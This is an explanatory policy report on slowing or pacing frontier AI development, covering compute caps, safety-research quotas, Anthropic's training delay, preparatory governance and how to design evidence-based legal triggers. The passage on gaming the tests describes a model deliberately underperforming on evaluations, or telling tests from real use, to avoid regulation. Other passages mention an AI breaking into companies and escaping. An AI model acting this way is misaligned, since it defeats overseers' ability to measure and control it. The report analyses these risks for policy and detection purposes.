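The group would start with the pause, because a government could impose it almost at once, then move on to either minimum shares or the rule about older models, but not both, and finally to a cap on risk. Regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the safety research. As in Plan A, this would leave a company little to gain from disguising capability research as safety research.

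The AI Futures Project thinks the cap is the best of the four if the assessors do their job well, because it rewards companies for anything that makes them safer, not only for going slowly. It acknowledges that 1 per cent a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. The group also worries that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked.

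Gan's results are a stronger reason for caution about the cap. He compares the proposals under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares lower the risk of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause that moves computing power into safety research lowers it by 21 to 68 points. But the cap lowers the risk by as much as 74 points under some assumptions and raises it by as much as 24 under others. The rule about older models also has mixed effects, from lowering the risk by 36 points to raising it by 12.

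The likely reason is that the cap and the older-models rule cause most of their delay late in takeoff. If safety research is weak then, the company spends many extra months with a dangerous model and learns little. The AI Futures Project sees late delay as an advantage, because AIs could by then do much of the safety research. It also expects a good cap to make companies withdraw a model they catch misbehaving, which Gan's version doesn't allow. So the cap may be better than it looks in his figures, but it needs assessors who can spot the danger and a company that will act on their findings.

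Minimum shares can do harm too. If safety research turned out to be useless, they would raise the risk by 5.4 points in Gan's main scenario, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level.

All the AI Futures Project's forecasters agreed in August that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can replace a company's human programmers. Their median dates for AI reaching that capability ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some thought starting immediately was clearly a good idea, while others thought it would make little difference or help slightly.

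### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment.

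The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still make little difference to when the world gets dangerous AI, because other companies are still training their models and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research.

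Growing computing power would shorten the delay caused by even a complete stop. If the company in Gan's scenario halted all capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff, then resumed with its usual share of a larger supply of chips, it would reach the end of takeoff only about 15 days late, according to his equations. A 12-month halt would delay it by about five months.

At the productivity Gan assumes, two or three extra days of ordinary safety research would remove only about 0.7 per cent of later hazard. The delay could still be worthwhile because of how Anthropic uses it. If better security stopped a rival from stealing the next model, it would protect the company's whole lead. A reader of StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

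Lifland calls the announcement a step in the right direction but wants far more. He thinks only an agreement with China, such as Plan A, is likely to buy enough time, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one. This is a firmer position than the group took in August. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks it is possible to build AI safely.

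### What the models agree on

In all these models, the benefit of a delay comes only from what people learn or build during it. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is zero when safety research is slow and the initial risk is moderate. In Gan's model, a slowdown without useful research makes a catastrophe more likely.

Rules that respond to evidence also do better in these models than dates fixed in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit changes as the regulator learns more, and the developers in Bostrom's model wait longer if the tests keep failing. In Gan's model, a regulator needs evidence about safety research before it can make any promise. These approaches work only if the regulator can see what companies are doing and can make them stop.

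The models differ mostly because of quantities that nobody has measured:

- the chance of catastrophe at full speed;
- how much a month of safety research lowers that chance;
- whether such research becomes more productive as AI improves;
- how much of what researchers learn from one model still applies to a stronger one;
- how much of the danger comes from running a model and how much from building the next.

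Small changes in a model's inputs can reverse its result. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 8.8 years if safety research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year, and no delay if it lowers the risk by 1 per cent a year. Governments currently have no way to measure which rate is closer to the truth.

The chance of catastrophe may never be measurable, since nobody can run takeoff many times and count the disasters. Researchers can more easily study how well safety knowledge carries over, by checking whether a method that catches deception in one model still works on its successor. The results would help to settle whether to pause early or late. Better evidence about productivity would also help in Gan's scenario, where a regulator that could rule out the lower values could cut customers' five-year losses from safety measures from 13 per cent to 4.1 per cent.

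## What can be put in place before the evidence is clear?

A government that doesn't know whether it will need to restrain AI can still build the means to do so. It can find out what companies are making, hire people who understand the technology, and decide in advance when limits would begin. Winter and Bullock's April 2026 essay "Radical Optionality" gives the fullest account of this position. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare thoroughly to regulate later.

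### The four assumptions of "Radical Optionality"

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. Somebody may build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits and avoid the harm.
3. A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight sooner or later.
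4. A government needs years to build the capacity for that oversight, so it can't wait until the systems exist.

The third is their answer to people who would leave AI to the market. They point out that someone who thinks regulation ruined nuclear power still wouldn't let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

The fourth matters most, because a government that could assemble a good regulator in a month would lose little by waiting. Winter and Bullock think it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft powers that are flexible and lawful. The temporary pause that the AI Futures Project proposes needs little preparation, but it would stop safety research along with everything else. To stop only the dangerous work, officials need tests, auditors and monitoring equipment, which take time to develop.

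The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would devote "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing is worthwhile when so much is at stake. The only downside they take seriously is harm to innovation. Their argument works better for money than for political capital. By their count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so legislators have to choose which preparations come first, however large the budget.

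### Information, expertise and flexible powers

Winter and Bullock treat gathering information about AI models as a high priority. Companies can publish facts about their models, which outsiders can then check, or report to the government in confidence, which lets them include trade secrets. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring confidential reports on safety tests and on how companies protect their model weights. About five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. None of them objected to the basic idea, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

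Employees may know things that companies leave out of their reports. California's SB 53 protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. Other employees have protection when they report illegal activity, but that may not help if the dangerous activity is legal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model like Mythos to the public without warning. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close much of this gap.

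Governments also need staff who can understand the information they receive. AI companies may pay many times a government salary, and US government hiring rules make recruitment slow. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of CAISI, the US testing centre, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British level far too low. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts that the government could call on in an emergency.

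They would also let agencies, not legislatures, define which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model, not counting earlier research. If the governor had signed the bill, California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, while an agency could have updated it much faster.

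### Barnett's list

Barnett is more concerned with hardware. He recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, tracking AI capabilities, and starting diplomacy.

He suggests that new chips should have to prove their location to work, because a location device is useless if the owner can switch it off. Governments should restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. They should also use export controls to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. Monitoring devices have to withstand attacks by states, which today's prototypes can't do.

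To track AI capabilities, Barnett would require companies to report what their models can do, any incidents, and how many chips they hold. Governments could also interview staff or station inspectors permanently at the companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their main data centres are.

These steps would leave developers free to train what they like, but are more intrusive than most of what Winter and Bullock propose. A university that has to rent its computing power loses some control over its research. Barnett thinks this loss is small compared with the benefit of keeping chips where inspectors can find them. Someone who thinks governments will never need to find the chips has less reason to accept it.

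### The employees' letter and the Institute for Progress

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the text. The signatories say that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time". No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

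The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the letter with 23 recommendations. Its researchers first checked the letter's claims and found good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. METR's November assessment has since strengthened the evidence for a speed-up, at least at Anthropic.

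IFP chose measures that would be worth having even if the danger never comes and that would do little to slow the spread of existing AI. It ruled out measures that would penalise cautious companies or create powers a government would be likely to misuse. Two of its recommendations concern disclosure, three concern the government's own expertise, and six concern verification. Two concern defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and two concern international cooperation. Seven would extend America's lead over China, and one would have CAISI write guidelines for a sudden rise in capabilities.

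IFP's most original proposals are on verification. Even by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical ways to verify how others use AI chips. IFP proposes that CAISI and the industry run a joint programme with shared test hardware and prizes. In one competition, teams would sign mock agreements about what they may run on their chips. A team would win money by cheating without getting caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. IFP warns that without verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because governments would have to rely on mass inspections or shut data centres down.

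Some of the proposals work against each other. IFP estimates that the American lead is about eight months and that better export controls and security might extend it to more than two years. A longer lead would give the United States more time to pause alone, but China would have less reason to trust an agreement that preserved the gap. IFP also wants Congress to make it easier to build and power data centres, which would leave more computing power available for a race if restraint later failed.

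The table shows what the main measures in the three proposals would keep possible. The times for laws, agencies and monitoring devices are rough because they are based on how long earlier efforts took.

| Measure | What it keeps possible | What it costs | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal models and incidents | Noticing a danger before release | A few emails a year from about five companies, under the Biden-era proposal | About two years if it needs a new law |
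| Whistleblower protection | Learning what companies leave out | Some frivolous lawsuits and a risk of leaked secrets | About two years for a new law |
| A larger CAISI | Testing models without relying on their developers | At least $84 million a year | About a year to begin, longer to reach the proposed 184 staff |
| Chip register and location checks | Finding the chips later | Paperwork, some privacy, and fewer direct sales to small buyers | From the next generation of chips; older ones need a search |
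| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Keeping the number of factories small | Lost sales and friction with China | Fairly quick under existing powers; longer if allies must agree |
| Monitoring devices | Limiting training while other work continues | Tens of millions of dollars for a good test cluster, then up to 1% on the price of a new data centre | One to two years to develop; about three from prototype to wide use |
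| Talks with China | A joint slowdown | Officials' time and some shared information | Already under way; a treaty could take years |

The slowest items to put in place mostly involve hardware, so a government that starts with reports and leaves the hardware until later may be able to see a danger but have no precise way to respond. IFP cites an estimate that a small data centre secure enough to keep a dangerous model away from foreign spies would cost $37 million to $50 million.

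### The evidence dilemma

Once a government has these tools, it still has to decide when to use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because AI can improve suddenly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or leave no way to reduce the risk.

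Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. The 2026 edition found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a safety test may miss a dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. But for harms that could be severe, it rejects a policy of waiting until they occur and then fixing them.

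The 2025 edition mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. A government can decide in advance what will happen if certain evidence appears, which lets development continue until someone finds a sign of danger. Or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. People who want to prepare now and restrict later generally prefer the first approach.

### Triggers in existing law

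Laws already contain simple triggers, such as compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that regulators have to compromise between what they care about, such as danger, and what they can measure, such as computing power.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the current rules and finds that they all base their thresholds on the computation used to train a model, and that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run it. A developer can therefore reach frontier abilities while staying below the threshold by letting a model work longer on each problem, fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. Regulators also depend on the companies' own figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The EU can change its threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

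A relative threshold would stay useful longer than a fixed one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That definition adjusts as the technology improves, but it would cover the leading companies even if AI stopped improving and posed no special danger.

Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, wants legislatures to pass laws now for several possible futures. Some rules would take effect when AI reached a set level of capability, while others would tighten gradually as models improved. Companies would know in advance what to expect, and legislators could act without guessing which future will arrive. Several AI companies have voluntarily made similar promises. Skladany objects that these don't bind every developer, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is enough.

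OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 supports the last objection. The company has pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" risk level before adequate controls are in place. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the attack on Hugging Face might have met that threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had.

### A trigger worked through

Suppose Congress wants limits to begin before AI can take over AI research. The AI Futures Project's milestone is the point at which AI can replace a company's human programmers. Inspectors can't observe that directly, so a law would have to use signs they can measure. The example below combines ideas from the AI Futures Project and IFP, but its thresholds are invented.

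| What to measure | Who measures it | Level that counts |
|---|---|---|
| The best internal model's score on secret AI research tasks | CAISI, which writes the tasks | As good as the company's researchers on 80% of them |
| The share of experimental computing power that goes to experiments AI designed | Auditors working inside the company | More than half |
| The rise in a combined index of capabilities over six months | CAISI and outside evaluators | Twice the earlier average |

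If a company reaches one of these levels, CAISI tests its models every month instead of every three months, and the company has to spend 5 per cent of its computing power on published safety research. If it reaches two, it has to meet the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for improving its models. The limits end after a year unless Congress renews them.

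Requiring two signs of danger before imposing limits reduces false alarms. Suppose there are three independent signs, each with a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a safe year and an 80 per cent chance when the danger is real. If the law required only one sign, the limits would begin needlessly in 27 per cent of safe years, but would fail to begin less than 1 per cent of the time when the danger was real. If it required two, false alarms would fall to about 3 per cent and misses would rise to about 10 per cent. If it required all three, there would be almost no false alarms, but about half of real dangers would be missed. It therefore makes sense to require one sign for closer testing and two for limits, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than an unnecessary limit.

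The law also has to allow for delay. If a model crosses a level just after a quarterly test, 13 weeks may pass before the next one. Add four weeks to analyse the results, two to confirm them and two for the company to comply, and the limits begin 21 weeks late. If capabilities rise by r points a month and the delay is L months, the trigger should be at

trigger level = dangerous level − r × L.

At two points a month, the margin below the dangerous level is about 10 points with quarterly tests and about 6 with monthly ones. If the rate of progress doubled during the delay, both margins would have to double.

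Somebody also has to decide what happens if CAISI is too slow. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI eventually test the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from delays, but it also gives them a reason to prefer a small agency. Congress could instead have limits begin automatically unless CAISI decided within two weeks that the signs were false. CAISI would then have little reason to hurry, which is one argument for the one-year expiry.

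### Can companies or models game the tests?

Leicht thinks conditional laws look elegant in theory but work very badly in practice. Companies can't plan for a vague condition, such as the judgement of an expert panel, but they can manipulate a precise one. A developer might train a model to do badly on the tests so that the law doesn't apply, or the model might underperform on its own. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to infer the level of risk from a score.

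The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect a model's deliberate underperformance. The auditors could give the model extra training on AI research tasks, which should bring out abilities it had been hiding, and use other AIs to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to fail. Catching a company that cheats this way seems plausible, since many employees would have to keep quiet. Nobody knows whether these methods would work on a model much better at deception than today's models.

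The share of experiments that AI designs is harder for a model to fake, because it depends on what the company does. But a company could have an employee sign each AI-written plan and count the experiment as human-designed. It is also optimistic to treat the measures as independent in the false-alarm calculation, since one deceptive model could lower both the task score and the capability index.

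Companies have less to gain from cheating when safety requirements increase gradually. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from banking, where regulators found that fixed thresholds encouraged banks to stay just below them. It proposes requirements that tighten when capabilities surge across the leading companies and relax in calmer periods. A company slightly below a given capability level would then face almost the same requirements as one slightly above it. However, an industry-wide measure could hide one company pulling ahead, so regulators would still need tests of each company.

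### What a warning shot can do

A warning shot can persuade people who would not be persuaded by test scores. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said he had felt the Hugging Face breach "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause its model training. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. More than four months later, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law.

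A government can't rely on learning about such an event promptly. Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own tests. IFP notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, would make developers report critical incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only in-house.

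Officials may also draw the wrong lesson from an alarming incident. If an AI breaks into companies by itself, a defence ministry might see it as a weapon and want a better one before its rivals have it. IFP expected Chinese organisations to have a model with Mythos's abilities by the end of 2026. Officials could take that forecast as a reason to strengthen US defences or to speed up US AI development.

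Preparation can influence what leaders do first after an event, even though it can't control how they interpret it. A law could require an independent investigation after any escape and suspend the model until the investigators report. The United States could also use its new incident channel to tell China what happened before either side starts to guess. If officials have already rehearsed these steps, racing is less likely to be the only plan they have ready. The president could still choose to race if he or she believes that China is close behind.

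### Why politicians may prefer something else

Leicht points out that legislators get little credit for a law that does nothing until some future condition is met. Voters can't see its effects, and the condition may never arise. He also thinks modest proposals fit poorly with dramatic warnings. If campaigners say that AI is the most dangerous technology in history and then ask for a reporting requirement, a politician may doubt that they mean it or look for someone with a bigger solution to champion.

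IFP proposes a minimum budget of $84 million a year for CAISI, which is small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment that the AI industry has announced. Winter and Bullock call for almost unlimited spending, which is in proportion to the danger they describe, though many of their specific requests are modest.

They reply that modest measures can pass. California and New York have enacted transparency laws, while they saw no realistic chance of a treaty banning frontier development in the near future. They argue that even people who prefer a ban should support these measures while campaigning for one. A conditional law can also include parts that take effect immediately, such as incident reports and whistleblower protections, so that its sponsors have something to show voters. Including them answers Leicht's point about credit better than his point about scale.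 The employees' letter may help with scale because its signatories build the technology and describe a danger large enough to justify more than a reporting rule.

### Abuse of power and endless preparation

A government with better tools for controlling AI companies may misuse them. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to take some of the same actions quickly.

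One proposal is for governments to build abilities that are hard to use against citizens, such as testing models, and to keep agencies under the supervision of elected politicians. It would also allow officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. These protections depend on a legislature willing to supervise. Flexible powers make supervision harder, because an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can extend its own authority. The US Supreme Court has also recently limited how much Congress may delegate.

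A published trigger can restrain the government as well as the companies. If the law specifies what officials must measure and what action the results require, officials have less room to single out a company they dislike. But whoever writes the secret tests has some control over when the trigger fires, so outside evaluators should be able to check the results.

Preparation also risks becoming a reason never to act. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter, but it did not commit either company to slowing down. In September, a group of legislators writing through the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to agree on their own pacing framework, with independent checks, because AI was likely to move faster than governments. The AI Futures Project sees a related problem with waiting for a milestone, because leaders may change their minds before AI reaches it, or agree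 that AI has reached it only after more dangerous milestones have passed.

The group therefore recommends testing some limits now, starting with a rule that companies spend 5 to 20 per cent of their computing power on published safety research. A trial would show whether auditors can enforce the rule at a time when mistakes would still do little harm. Congress could also set a deadline for the preparation. For example, if CAISI had no working test by the end of 2027, a simpler limit on computing power could take effect automatically. Companies that wanted to avoid this cruder limit would then have a reason to help finish the test.
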